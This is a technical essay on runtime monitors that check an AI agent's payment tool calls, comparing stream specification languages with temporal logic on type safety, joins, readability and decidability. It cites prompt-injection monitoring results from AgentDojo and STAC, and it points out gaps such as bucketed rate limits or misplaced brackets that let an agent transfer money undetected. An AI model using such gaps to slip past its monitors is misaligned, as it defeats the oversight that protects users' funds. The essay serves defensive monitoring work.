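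Neither "known" nor "paid" has a `close` clause, so both keep their copies until the session ends. If users could delete payees from the address book, and an input stream "removed" carried the deleted names, the line `close when p == removed` in "known" would free the memory for each deleted payee. It would also make the rule stricter, because the next payment to that payee would have no matching copy and would trigger a report.

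In "paid", closing copies to save memory can hide violations. Suppose each copy closes after an hour without transfers. A's copy closes at minute 70, and its total of 200 is lost. The transfer of 120 at minute 90 then starts a new copy at 120, so the monitor never reports that A has received 320.

### Access to a copy that may not exist

The `hold` and offset operators have defaults for missing values, but a direct access such as `paid(p)` does not. Baumeister and colleagues prove that only direct accesses can make an RTLola monitor fail at run time. They also show that no algorithm can determine for every specification whether it is free of such failures.

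Approving a direct access is difficult because a checker has to determine whether one "when" condition implies another, and these conditions may contain whole-number arithmetic. The proof uses Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication for which no general decision procedure exists.

RTLola's type checker instead tests a stricter condition. It gives each stream a refinement type, which describes the moments when the stream has a value. The pacing gives a set of moments, such as every transfer, and the "when" condition narrows it. A direct access from one parameterized stream to another passes the check if it meets three requirements:

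- The accessed copy has a value whenever the accessing copy needs it.
- The accessed copy exists for as long as the accessing copy does.
- The two copies are sure to have the same parameter, because both `spawn` clauses take it from the same expression.

For instance, this stream may access paid(p) directly:

```
output near_limit(p)
  spawn with payee
  eval when p == payee with paid(p) > 250
```

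Both streams get their parameter from "payee" and have values only at transfers to that payee. If the author replaced paid(p) with known(p), the checker would reject the specification, because "known" gets its parameter from "found", and nothing guarantees that a lookup returned the transfer's payee. To use known(p), the author has to write a default, as in the R3 trigger, where the default decides the verdict.

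The checker mostly compares text, so it cannot infer that i > 7 implies i > 5. It does handle "and", according to the RTLola tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues, so a stream with the condition `p == payee && amount > 100` could also access paid(p).

Timers add another source of failure. In the opening example of *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, one stream computes the average distance to each nearby aircraft every second, starting when the aircraft first appears. A trigger reads that average every second, starting when the aircraft comes close. If the two timers start half a second apart, the average never has a new value when the trigger reads it. The type checker rejects the example for this reason.

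Baumeister and colleagues prove that every specification that passes the type check runs without such errors. A second test ensures that the values are unique. The test allows a cycle in the dependency graph if it goes through a `close` condition, because closing a copy affects only later events. Otherwise, every reference in the cycle must be part of a value's computation, and at least one must have a nonzero offset. The cycle from "paid" to itself satisfies this second condition.

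These checks run once, before monitoring starts. On a 2020 laptop, the type check took 0.69 milliseconds for a nine-line deadline rule and 611 milliseconds for an 86-line specification that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area. Artificial worst cases with up to 100 streams and as many conditions took less than 18 seconds. The guarantee covers only missing values, so the version of R4 that closes A's copy too early would also pass the check.

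### Data from outside the trace

Some lists of payees exist before a session begins, such as a company's approved suppliers. Finkbeiner and colleagues extend RTLola so that a monitor can query an external database instead of storing such a list itself. A rule that requires every payee to be an approved supplier could start like this:

```
input answer : (QueryId, Int)
output ask : QueryId @payee :=
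  query("SELECT count(*) FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?1",
        with: payee, into: answer)
```

At each transfer, the monitor replaces ?1 with the payee's name, sends the query and continues its other work. The result arrives later on the input stream "answer", with the query's identifier. Results can arrive out of order, so a parameterized stream with one copy for each identifier keeps them separate. RTLola checks in advance that the database returns the declared type of data. If the database cannot provide type information, the specification writer can use an unchecked version and handle errors within the specification.

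A separate status stream shows whether each query succeeded. The rule's author has to decide how the rule treats a failed query. If a failure counts as approval, an agent can pay anyone while the database is down.

Finkbeiner and colleagues compared several ways to find the nearest power-line pole to a drone. These are the total times for a trace with 190 queries:

| Method | 10,000 poles | 100,000 poles | 1.7 million poles |
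|---|---|---|---|
| RTLola with parameterized streams | 876 ms | 24.4 s | infeasible |
| SQLite, a general-purpose database | 1.04 s | 11.6 s | 250 s |
| Tile38, a geographic database | 4.0 ms | 3.9 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Their own geographic index | 2.8 ms | 2.7 ms | 3.0 ms |

With ten times as many poles, RTLola alone took 28 times as long. Finding the nearest pole is harder than finding a payee by name, though, because any pole might be the nearest. The experiment shows that parameterized streams are a poor way to search large tables, but it doesn't measure how fast RTLola would be on R3.

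### Known payees in recorded agent runs

The AgentDojo study by Kekatos and colleagues shows how much it helps to follow a payee across calls. It replays recorded runs through MonPoly, without running any agent. The data are 6,899 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, 483 attacks from STAC (a collection in which harmless-looking calls add up to a harmful result), and 571 records from the safety benchmark R-Judge.

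A script classifies each tool call by keywords in the tool's name. For example, "transfer" and "send_money" indicate a financial action. Five generic rules then require an earlier approval for each class of risky action. Kekatos and colleagues compare the violations with the benchmarks' own labels for successful attacks. On STAC, MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon (a version of MonPoly with a formally verified algorithm) all reported violations in the same 347 attacks.

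The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the generic transfer rule fires at every transfer. The known-payee rule has the same form as R3:

```
transfer(p) AND NOT (ONCE known_payee(p))
```

A payee counts as known if its account number appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. The known-payee rule raised far fewer false alarms on honest banking runs than the generic rule, but it also detected fewer attacks. The generic rule fired 1.8 times as often on successful attacks as on honest runs, and the known-payee rule 2.9 times as often.

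A similar rule for email flags a message only if its recipient never appeared in the user's contacts or other structured records. It reduced the false alarm rate on honest office runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The false alarm rates are based on only 46 runs, but across 1,376 honest office runs pooled from many models, the narrower rule removed 37 false alarms and added none.

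Rules of this kind can be only as reliable as the trace records they use.

### Lookups and joins

Kekatos and colleagues chose MonPoly partly because they consider RTLola and TeSSLa weaker at "first-order joins over unbounded domains", which they say their payee and recipient rules need. A join combines database records that share a value. In the known-payee rule, the current transfer already contains the payee's name, so the monitor only checks whether that name is in a set. The RTLola version of R3 does this with one short stream definition and a trigger. The email rule needs the same kind of lookup, so neither rule supports this reason for choosing MonPoly.

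Matching several values is no harder than matching one if they all appear in the current call. Pedregal and colleagues track network connections with a stream that has one copy for each pair of source and destination addresses. A rule that requires an approval for the exact payee and amount could similarly use a stream with one copy for each pair of payee and amount.

A join is harder when the value that connects two records doesn't appear in the current call. Suppose a scanner checks documents for fraud, sometimes after the agent has read them. The agent must not pay anyone whose account details it read in a document that the scanner has flagged. In MFOTL, the violation is:

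```
transfer(i, p, a) AND (EXISTS d. (ONCE read(d, p)) AND (ONCE flagged(d)))
```

The transfer names the payee p but not the document d. The monitor has to find the documents that mentioned p and check whether the scanner flagged any of them.

RTLola can express this rule too, with a feature that the tutorial calls instance aggregation. It combines values from many copies of a stream, using functions such as "exists", "sum" or "count". The option "fresh" includes only the copies that received a value at the current event:

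```
output flagged(d)
  spawn with scanned_doc
  eval when d == scanned_doc with true

output source(p, d)
  spawn with (read_payee, read_doc)
  eval @payee when p == payee with flagged(d).hold(or: false)

trigger source.aggregate(over_instances: fresh, using: exists)
```

"scanned_doc" carries the documents that the scanner flags. Suppose the agent reads A's details in document D1 and B's in D2, and the scanner then flags D1. At the next transfer to A, only source(A, D1) gets a new value, which is true, so the trigger fires. A transfer to B sets source(B, D2) to false.

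This specification works for any number of payees and documents, but its author had to plan the search by choosing which pairs to store, when to evaluate them and which copies to combine. MonPoly derives this plan from the formula.

The difference grows with each additional link. If the scanner flags the people who shared documents instead of the documents themselves, the formula needs one more variable and one more condition:

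```
transfer(i, p, a) AND (EXISTS d, s. (ONCE read(d, p))
                       AND (ONCE shared(s, d)) AND (ONCE flagged(s)))
```

In RTLola, the stream "source" must now depend on whether anyone who shared its document is on the flagged list. The tutorial's instance aggregation covers either all copies or all fresh ones, so it cannot select only the people linked to one document. The author could add a stream with one copy per document and update it whenever someone shares the document or the scanner flags someone who shared it. The two orders of events, sharing first or flagging first, would need separate equations. In TeSSLa or HLola, the author could store the links in maps and write a function that searches them.

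Each stream value can also be a whole table, with joins as functions on those tables. Havelund, Reger and colleagues do this with Lola in their comparison of five ways to monitor events with data. Their example is a known programming error in which a program creates a collection from a map, creates an iterator over the collection, changes the map, and then keeps using the iterator. The monitor has to connect the change to the later use through the collection, because the event for the change identifies only the map and the event for the later use identifies only the iterator.

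Kekatos and colleagues' argument is therefore right about effort when a rule has several such links, but stream languages can still express these rules.

Joins also make it harder to divide the work among several monitors. For R3 and R4, one monitor could process all of A's events and another all of B's. In the scanner rule, a flagged document may concern any payee, so both monitors must receive that event. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*, split event streams by data value and note that some rules require duplicating data. They split the streams because existing monitors for such formulas could handle only a few thousand events per second, which is far more than a single agent produces.

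## Is a stream specification harder to read as a statement of the rule?

A stream specification is harder to read when its equations describe the monitor's memory instead of the rule, which happens mostly with rules about order. For totals and counts, the equations usually read much like the English rule. Temporal logic formulas look clearer for rules about order, but people in experiments often misread even short ones.

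### What "declarative" can mean

People call both kinds of language declarative. The word can mean that the order of the lines doesn't matter, that parts combine without side effects, or that the user writes what must hold and leaves the computation to the tool.

Order doesn't matter in either style. "φ and ψ" means the same as "ψ and φ", and an author can write R1's trigger above the equation for "total" without changing any verdict. As Baumeister and colleagues explain in their RTLola tutorial, the tool uses the dependency graph to evaluate each stream after the streams whose current values it needs. The tutorial also compares equations to variable assignments, but a programmer who takes the comparison literally may write total = total + amount, which Lola rejects because it has no offset.

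Both styles also avoid side effects. In Lola, according to *Declarative Stream Runtime Verification (hLola)*, a function always returns the same result for the same arguments. A new stream that reads "total" therefore cannot affect R1. Editing an existing stream is less safe, because several rules may share it. If a colleague adds a daily reset to "total" for a new rule, R1 changes from a session limit to a daily limit, even though its trigger is the same. The MFOTL formula for R1 contains its own sum, so a change to another formula cannot affect it.

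The styles differ more in how directly they say what must hold. D’Angelo and colleagues call runtime specifications "descriptive in nature", in contrast to Lustre programs, which have to be executable. Lola's formal definition supports this, since it asks only for streams that solve the equations. But equations can fit that definition and still read like a program. Suppose an agent may transfer money only after an approval that nobody has since revoked. Here is the rule as a formula and then as a stream specification:

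```
always (transfer → (not revoke since approve))

ok = approve or (not revoke and ok[-1, false])
trigger transfer and not ok
```

The formula relates each transfer to earlier events. The equation describes how to update one bit, and the reader has to work out that this bit is true exactly when an approval is in force. To do that, the reader checks that the claim holds at the first event and that every later event keeps it true. An experienced reader can do this at a glance for one bit, but needs longer for R2's comparison of two timestamps. The need to limit memory also makes stream specifications harder to read. Of the two request-and-grant specifications shown earlier, the one closer to the English sentence is the one whose memory can grow.

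This objection is weak for R1. The session total is part of the rule in English, so "total" isn't just the monitor's bookkeeping. Temporal logic formulas can also be indirect. The correct MTL version of R2 lists 1,891 ways to divide an hour, and the formula for the carry-over allowance takes a minimum over every possible starting day.

### Small choices that change the rule

D'Angelo and colleagues define "until" twice in their 2005 paper, with a default past the end of the trace that is true in one example and false in the other. On the seven-step trace described earlier, changing the default from false to true reverses five of the seven verdicts.

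Logicians call these two meanings weak and strong "until". The strong version requires ψ to happen eventually, and the weak version does not. Under the rule "no transfer until an approval", a session with no transfers and no approvals breaks the strong version but satisfies the weak one. The rule's author probably wants the weak version. In a stream equation, the choice appears as "true" or "false", though a reviewer may not see what it does. In a formula, the choice is part of the operator's definition, which the reader has to know.

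Comparison signs cause similar trouble. In the 2005 paper's counting example, as noted earlier, the printed trigger is s ≤ 0, although the rule needs s < 0. If s is the number of approvals minus the number of payments, a short run gives these results:

| Event | s | Printed trigger, s ≤ 0 | Correct trigger, s < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup | 0 | violation | |
| approval | 1 | | |
| payment | 0 | violation | |
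| second payment | −1 | violation | violation |

The printed trigger reports a violation at the opening lookup, before the agent has paid anyone. That trigger would be correct for a stricter rule requiring that approvals always outnumber payments.

The RTLola tutorial contains a similar slip. Its first specification should raise a warning when a drone is near an obstacle and moving toward it. The stream "closer" tests whether the previous distance is greater than or equal to the current one, using the current distance as the default when there is no previous one. It is therefore true at the first event and whenever the distance stays the same, so a drone hovering beside a tree would set off the alarm. Replacing >= with > fixes both cases. The same mistake can occur in MFOTL. The earlier formula for "refunds never outnumber payments" would report equal counts if it used r >= q instead of r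 > q.

Defaults can also stand in for missing data. When the tutorial's obstacle becomes a moving aircraft, the specification uses 0.0 for any coordinate that has not arrived yet, which places the aircraft at latitude 0 and longitude 0 until it first reports its position. A rule that limits each transfer to the last known account balance would have the same problem. A default of 0 would make every transfer before the first balance check a violation, while a very large default would allow them all.

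For a counter that resets, a pair of brackets can decide what counts:

```
total = (if reset then 0 else total[-1, 0]) + amount
total = if reset then 0 else (total[-1, 0] + amount)
```

If the transfer of 10 at minute 100 is in the same event as a reset, the first equation gives 10 and the second gives 0. Under the second, an agent could transfer any amount in the same event as a reset without using any of its budget. The MFOTL formula with SINCE agrees with the first equation, because "φ since ψ" holds whenever ψ holds now. A reader who doesn't remember this detail cannot tell from the formula whether the transfer counts.

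### Named streams and operator libraries

D'Angelo and colleagues expected Lola to need shorthand for common constructs and better explanations of violations. Later stream languages offer partial remedies for both.

One remedy is to name the parts of a rule. Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *HLola*, check that a drone is in a good position whenever it takes a picture. Slightly simplified, their main equation is:

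```
all_ok_capturing = capturing implies
                   (height_ok and near and roll_ok and pitch_ok)
```

Each of the four conditions has its own equation. For example, "near" means less than one unit of distance from the target. A reader can compare the main equation with the English rule first and look up the details later. If the rule fails, the reader can see from the four streams which condition was false, but only if the specification's author declared them as outputs. The example declares them with "define" instead, and HLola does not report streams declared that way.

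The payments rules can use the same pattern:

```
may_pay = payee_ok and total_ok and rate_ok and payee_total_ok
trigger transfer and not may_pay
```

At minute 120 only "rate_ok" is false, and at minute 200 only "total_ok" is false. Four separate formulas would also identify the broken rule, but with streams the operator can see the running total that made "total_ok" false.

No tool checks that a name fits its equation, however. A reader who trusts the name "closer" has little reason to examine the comparison sign. Tests can help. *Declarative Stream Runtime Verification* includes a test of the operator "historically", which is true as long as a condition has held at every event so far. The test uses QuickCheck, which runs Haskell programs on random inputs, to check that "historically p" is last true exactly one position before p is first false. A similar test of "closer" would have exposed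 the error as soon as it generated two equal distances in a row.

The other remedy is a library of temporal operators. In HLola, "once" and "since" are functions that take streams and return a new stream. The 2020 version needs 21 lines of code for its library of past LTL operators and 29 lines for MTL. With the library, the approval rule becomes a formula inside a stream specification, again in simplified notation:

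```
ok = transfer implies (not revoke since approve)
```

The author no longer writes an offset or a default. The library sets the default to false for "once" and "since" and to true for "historically", so every rule that uses these operators treats the first event the same way. The LTL library also has numeric operators, including one that counts how often a condition has failed and one that computes the share of failures. An author can therefore write R3's order condition as a formula and R1's total as an equation in the same file.

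This answers much of the objection about readability, but readers still need to know how the library defines its operators. Time bounds in the MTL library count positions in the trace, because each operator expands into a series of offsets. In an agent's log with one position per event, "within 10" means within ten events, not ten minutes.

The library's "until" also differs from MFOTL's when its interval starts later than the present. In MFOTL, the rule "no transfer until an approval", with the approval due two or three events from now, forbids any transfer from now until the approval. The code that Gorostiaga and Sánchez print starts checking two events from now, so it allows a transfer at the current event and the next. Both definitions are usable, but someone who learned one could easily misread a rule that uses the other.

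Working inside Haskell has another drawback. HLola translates a specification into Haskell code, and Gorostiaga and Sánchez warn that the compiler's error messages for this code can be cryptic.

### How well people read formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand LTL. They began after a research talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. Their participants were students in an applied logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. A first round with 90 students helped them find good questions. In three later rounds, participants translated LTL into English and English into LTL, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

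| Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The formulas often had only two or three operators. About half of the 57 students and most of the 11 confused weak and strong "until", a distinction that the default value controls in Lola.

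The most common mistake participants made when writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For the payments agent, the formula "transfer → once lookup" without "always" applies only to the first event. That event is a lookup, so the formula holds no matter what the agent does afterward. Stream authors can't make this mistake, because an equation applies at every event.

Another common error concerned the sentence "The Red light is on in exactly one state". Two formal methods researchers and 15 students wrote a formula meaning that the light is on at some point and never again after that. Their formula also allows the light to come on several times before that point. With streams, an author could count the states in which the light is on and check at the end that the count is 1.

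These error rates may be higher than in practice, since participants weren't supposed to use a tool to check what their formulas meant. Greenman and colleagues note that a tool wouldn't catch every mistake, because the system and the formula can be wrong in the same way.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a harder task. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to numeric measurements such as position or speed. The 62 participants included 13 familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 layouts of a capture-the-flag game, each with an STL specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan satisfying it would lose.

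Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

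Participants had to reason about game plans as well as read STL, so the score doesn't measure reading alone. The tendency to approve specifications is still a concern for agent rules. A reviewer who stops after finding one run that a rule handles correctly could easily miss the misplaced brackets in the reset equation, whether a colleague or a language model wrote them.

Siu and colleagues also presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Descriptive stream names may likewise make a specification feel easier to read without making it easier to check. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested this with anyone other than the papers' authors.

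There seems to be no published experiment in which people read the same rules as stream equations and as temporal logic formulas. The closest evidence is *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020), which reports two experiments with 216 participants in total. The experiments compared linear temporal logic (LTL) with Event Processing Language (EPL), which expresses rules as queries over a stream of events, and with property specification patterns, which are ready-made templates such as "lookup precedes transfer". Participants understood the patterns best, then EPL, then LTL.

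Czepa and Zdun had predicted that EPL would do better than LTL because EPL queries state separately which events change the verdict. The stream "ok" in the approval rule works similarly, since an approval makes it true and a revocation makes it false. Their result is therefore some evidence that describing a rule through state changes need not make it harder to understand. The evidence is indirect because EPL uses queries, while a stream language uses equations with offsets and defaults.

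The patterns also did best when 215 participants wrote rules themselves in an experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019, *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*). Rules were more often correct overall when written with patterns than in EPL or LTL, although more advanced users seemed to do equally well with patterns and EPL. HLola could offer such patterns as library functions. A rule author would then write something like `precedes(lookup, transfer)`, and one person could check its offset and default once for everyone.

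## What can be proved about a rule set before it runs?

If rules use only true-or-false values, a program can check them in advance in either style, although the work may grow exponentially with the rules' length. Once rules contain data, no method always works in either style. With two integer streams, or with the variables and quantifiers of MFOTL, it is impossible to decide in general whether a trigger can ever fire. Spending caps are an important exception because their counters only go up and the monitor compares each one with a fixed limit.

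### Four questions

An author may want to know four things before an agent runs under a set of rules:

- **Can a rule ever fire?** The first RTLola rule about the age of a lookup could not, because its stream never had a value.
- **Do two versions agree?** R2 can compare two timestamps or count the transfers in a window, and the author may want proof that both give the same verdicts.
- **Is a rule redundant?** If R1's limit were 300 instead of 500, R4 would add nothing, since a payee can't receive more than 300 unless the session total also exceeds 300.
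- **Do rules conflict?** R1 to R4 only forbid things, so an agent that makes no transfers obeys them all. A conflict appears when the agent also has a task. For example, an instruction to pay A a bill of 350 conflicts with R4.

A program that answers the first question can often answer the others. To compare two versions, the author adds a trigger that fires when their verdicts differ and checks whether it can ever fire. To test whether R4 is redundant, the author uses the trigger "R4 broken and R1 not broken". To test for a conflict, the author uses "bill paid and no rule broken". If that last trigger can never fire, the agent can't pay the bill within the rules.

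### Rules with only true and false

The fair comparison is between LTL and Lola restricted to true-or-false streams. Computer scientists classify these problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the specification gets longer. For a problem in P, time grows at most polynomially. For a problem in PSPACE, memory grows at most polynomially, but time may grow exponentially. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow exponential time and memory, respectively. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

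Deciding whether some trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. Bozzelli and Sánchez translate LTL into Boolean Lola in linear time, with one stream for each part of the formula. They show that deciding whether a Boolean Lola specification has a solution for at least one input trace is also PSPACE-complete.

A small trick turns "can this trigger fire?" into that question. Let "bad" be the trigger's condition, and let "ended" be true only at the last event, as in the earlier request-and-grant rule:

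```
fired = bad or fired[-1, false]
must  = if (ended implies fired) then must else not must
```

The second equation reduces to `must = must` when the condition in brackets is true, and to `must = not must`, which has no solution, when it is false. If the rest of the specification has a solution for every trace, the whole specification has a solution for exactly those traces on which `bad` is true at least once.

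The algorithm searches for such a trace event by event and keeps a window of stream values that reaches as far back and as far forward as the largest offsets. With 20 Boolean streams and −1 as the only offset, a window holds 40 bits, so there are about 10^12 possible windows. The search can therefore take a long time, but the algorithm never has to store all the windows.

Other questions about Boolean Lola can be harder:

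| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does some trace have a solution? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some trace have several solutions? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does every trace have exactly one solution? | in EXPTIME, and at least as hard as PSPACE |
| Does some trace have no solution? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Do two specifications have the same solutions? | EXPSPACE-complete |

The last two need more memory because the algorithm has to rule out every possible output for a trace, so it tracks sets of windows. Checks on monitors rarely need that extra memory. A well-formed specification has exactly one solution for each trace, so an author can compare two versions by putting both in one specification and adding a stream that is true when their outputs differ. Checking whether this stream can ever be true is again a PSPACE problem, as hard as it is for LTL.

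Boolean Lola can also express more than LTL. Bozzelli and Sánchez prove that it describes exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of traces that a finite automaton can recognise. LTL describes only some of them. It cannot express "every odd-numbered event is a log entry", for instance, but Lola can:

```
odd = not odd[-1, false]
trigger odd and not log
```

A Boolean specification can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent automaton. For example, R1's automaton has 502 states, but nine Boolean streams can store the total in binary, with 501 standing for "over the limit".

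Lola's well-formedness check rejects some harmless equations, but this does not limit what Boolean specifications can express. Every Boolean specification with exactly one solution per trace has a well-formed equivalent, although constructing it may take doubly exponential time. To evaluate a Boolean specification on a recorded trace, an auditor needs only two passes, one forward and one backward, however the specification mixes references to the past and the future. The forward pass saves the possible windows at each position, and the backward pass selects the correct one.

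### TeSSLa's Boolean and timed fragments

Convent and colleagues study two restricted versions of TeSSLa. In one, the Boolean fragment, streams carry only true or false, and a rule may compare timestamps only to see which is later. This fragment is as expressive as deterministic finite-state transducers, which are automata that produce an output for each input. They state that a program can decide in polynomial time whether two specifications in this fragment are equivalent.

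That figure is too low. Scheffel (2021), in *Expressiveness and Complexity of Stream-based Specification Languages*, puts the problem in EXPTIME. Comparing two transducers takes polynomial time, but the transducer can be exponentially larger than the specification. Each `last` operator has three possible states, for no value yet, a latest value of true, and a latest value of false, so ten operators can produce 3^10 = 59,049 states. Scheffel doesn't claim that EXPTIME is the best possible bound. A search that builds states only as it reaches them, as for Boolean Lola, should need only polynomial memory.

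The timed fragment can also test whether one event happened within a fixed time of another. It corresponds to deterministic timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. Convent and colleagues report that equivalence is PSPACE-complete for this fragment. Their proof extends the same translation, so the size of the automaton matters here too.

R2 can be written in the timed fragment with its sliding window intact, so a program can decide whether two versions of R2 written this way agree on every possible trace. The specification assigns the transfers in turn to three streams, so the previous event on a stream is always the transfer three places earlier. On the payments trace, the first stream has events at minutes 10, 100 and 200, the second at 20 and 110, and the third at 90 and 120. Only the third stream has consecutive events at most 60 minutes apart, so the trace violates R2 at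 minute 120.

Neither fragment can store payees' names, so R3 and R4 need something stronger.

### Why data makes the questions undecidable

MFOTL can express R3 and R4, but no algorithm can decide for every MFOTL formula whether it can ever be true. The events of a run build up finite tables of data, such as the list of pairs for which "once shared(x, y)" holds. A trace can put any pairs on that list, and a formula can state any first-order property of it. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether some finite collection of data satisfies it. The limit therefore applies even to MFOTL formulas without sums or time bounds. Many individual formulas are still easy to analyse. For example, R3 can fire, since the agent might pay someone before making any lookup.

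The same limit applies to streams that contain only numbers. A two-counter machine runs a numbered program in which each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it isn't. The instruction also determines which one runs next. Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the machine halts.

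A Lola specification can simulate the machine, with one step for each event. Here is a short program that sets counter a to 2 and then moves its contents to counter b:

1. Add 1 to a and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to a and go to line 3.
3. If a is 0, go to line 5. Otherwise subtract 1 from a and go to line 4.
4. Add 1 to b and go to line 3.
5. Halt.

The Lola version needs two integer streams for the counters, and the streams "line" and "next" for the current and next instruction:

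```
line = next[-1, 1]
a    = if line = 1 or line = 2 then a[-1, 0] + 1
       else if line = 3 and a[-1, 0] > 0 then a[-1, 0] - 1
       else a[-1, 0]
b    = if line = 4 then b[-1, 0] + 1 else b[-1, 0]
next = if line = 1 then 2
       else if line = 2 or line = 4 then 3
       else if line = 3 and a[-1, 0] > 0 then 4
       else 5
trigger line = 5
```

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
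| line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The trigger fires at the eighth event, whatever the agent does. Any other two-counter program translates in the same way, and its trigger fires on a long enough trace if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can therefore decide for every Lola specification whether a trigger can fire, because it would solve the halting problem.

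The specification passes all of Lola's own checks and is easy to run. Every loop in its dependency graph has negative weight, and the monitor has to remember only three values from the previous event. Even so, it is impossible in general to predict what the specification will do.

Ray proves the same result for a broad class of agent monitors with two counters that can decrease and be tested for zero. Ray concludes that no tool can check every rule set in such a language for rules that never fire.

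Real monitors store integers in a fixed number of bits, so they have finitely many states. But two 32-bit counters have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible combinations of values, which is too many to check one by one.

### Checking sessions of limited length

Rule authors can still get a definite answer if a session has a maximum length. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) turns Lola equations into formulas with a separate variable for each stream at each position, as in the earlier list of nine equations for R1's running total.

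Kallwies and colleagues use the formulas to monitor systems when some inputs are missing or imprecise. In their example, a rule limits the sum of a processor's last three load readings to 15. The first reading is missing, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The sum at the fourth reading no longer includes the missing value, so it is 16 and breaks the rule. A method that records only a range for each sum puts this one between 12 and 20, which is too wide to determine whether the rule is broken. With the formulas, the unknown value cancels out, leaving exactly 16.

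An author could give the same kind of formulas to a constraint solver before any run. If a session can have at most 50 calls, the solver would look for 50 non-negative amounts that break R4 but not R1. For rules that use only true-or-false logic, addition and comparison, a solver can in principle always find such a trace or prove that none exists. However, the formulas grow with the maximum session length, and the result does not cover longer sessions.

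### Counters that only go up

Ray also describes a class of rules for which a program can decide, without limiting the session's length, whether a violation is possible. The problem is in PSPACE for this class. A rule set may combine three kinds of monitor:

- a monitor with a fixed number of memory cells for data values, which it can only test for equality, as in "only the user who logged in may open the file"
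- a keyed monitor, which has a small state and some counters for each key, such as each payee, where every call names one key and affects only that key's copy
- a monitor with a fixed list of global counters, such as one for each type of resource

The counters may only increase. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the current call, with a constant. No monitor may read another's state. The rule set is broken as soon as any monitor reports a violation.

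R4 shows why these restrictions help. A payee's total has no upper limit, since an agent could go on paying after breaking the rule. But once the total exceeds 300, its exact size no longer matters, because it can never come down. Ray therefore replaces every value above 300 with 301, a step called cap saturation. A's total after the transfer at minute 90 becomes 301 instead of 320, and a transfer of 5,000 also counts as 301. Every test against the limit still gives the same result.

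Each payee's counter now has only 302 possible values, but the number of payees is unlimited, and ten payees already give about 6 × 10^24 combinations. Ray avoids this by following a single payee. If a run breaks R4, it does so for one payee first, and removing the events that concern other payees leaves a shorter run that still breaks the rule. In the payments trace, only A's lookup and the transfers of 200 and 120 remain, and the second transfer still brings A's total to 320. The algorithm therefore has to search only 302 states to determine whether R4 can fire for any payee.

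The search would go wrong if refunds could lower a total. Totals of 320 and 400 would both become 301, but a refund of 50 would bring the first payee back under the limit, at 270, and leave the second over it, at 350.

The four payments rules fit into the class as follows:

| Rule | In the class? | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | yes | one global counter, compared with 500 |
| R2 | only with fixed time buckets | one counter per bucket, compared with 3 |
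| R3 | yes, if each lookup event returns one payee | one true-or-false value per payee |
| R4 | yes | one counter per payee, compared with 300 |

The condition on R3 matters because a call may affect only one key. If a lookup returns ten payees, the trace has to record it as ten events.

R2 is the awkward case because transfers have to drop out of the count after 60 minutes and the counters can't go down. Ray's solution is to divide time into fixed buckets and use the bucket's number as a key, so each new bucket starts with a fresh counter. A trusted clock has to supply the number.

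That changes the rule. With one-hour buckets starting at minute 0, the payments trace has two transfers in the first hour, three in the second, and one in each of the next two. None of these counts exceeds three, so the bucket version misses the violation at minute 120. An agent could make three transfers at minute 119 and three more at minute 120 without violating the bucket version. TeSSLa's timed fragment is the better choice for analysing R2 itself.

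The ban on monitors reading each other's state also limits which questions the theorem covers. Two versions of R4 can share one keyed monitor that reports an error when their verdicts differ, so a program can compare them. But following a single payee can't show whether R1 can break while R4 holds, because one payee can't receive more than 500 without first exceeding 300. The smallest example has two payees, one receiving 300 and the other 201. Ray's theorem doesn't cover this question, though a program could still settle it, since at most 501 payees can matter before the total reaches 501.

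Ray proves the theorem by hand. A script also compares the simplified counters with exact ones, but only for limits up to three, and checks the reduction to one key on traces of up to five events.

### Comparing two counters

A rule such as "refunds never outnumber payments" falls outside Ray's class because it compares two counters. Allowing such comparisons would make the problem undecidable again, even if every counter only went up. The difference between a counter of additions and a counter of subtractions would act as a counter that can go down, and it would be zero when the two were equal. Four rising counters could therefore simulate the two-counter machine.

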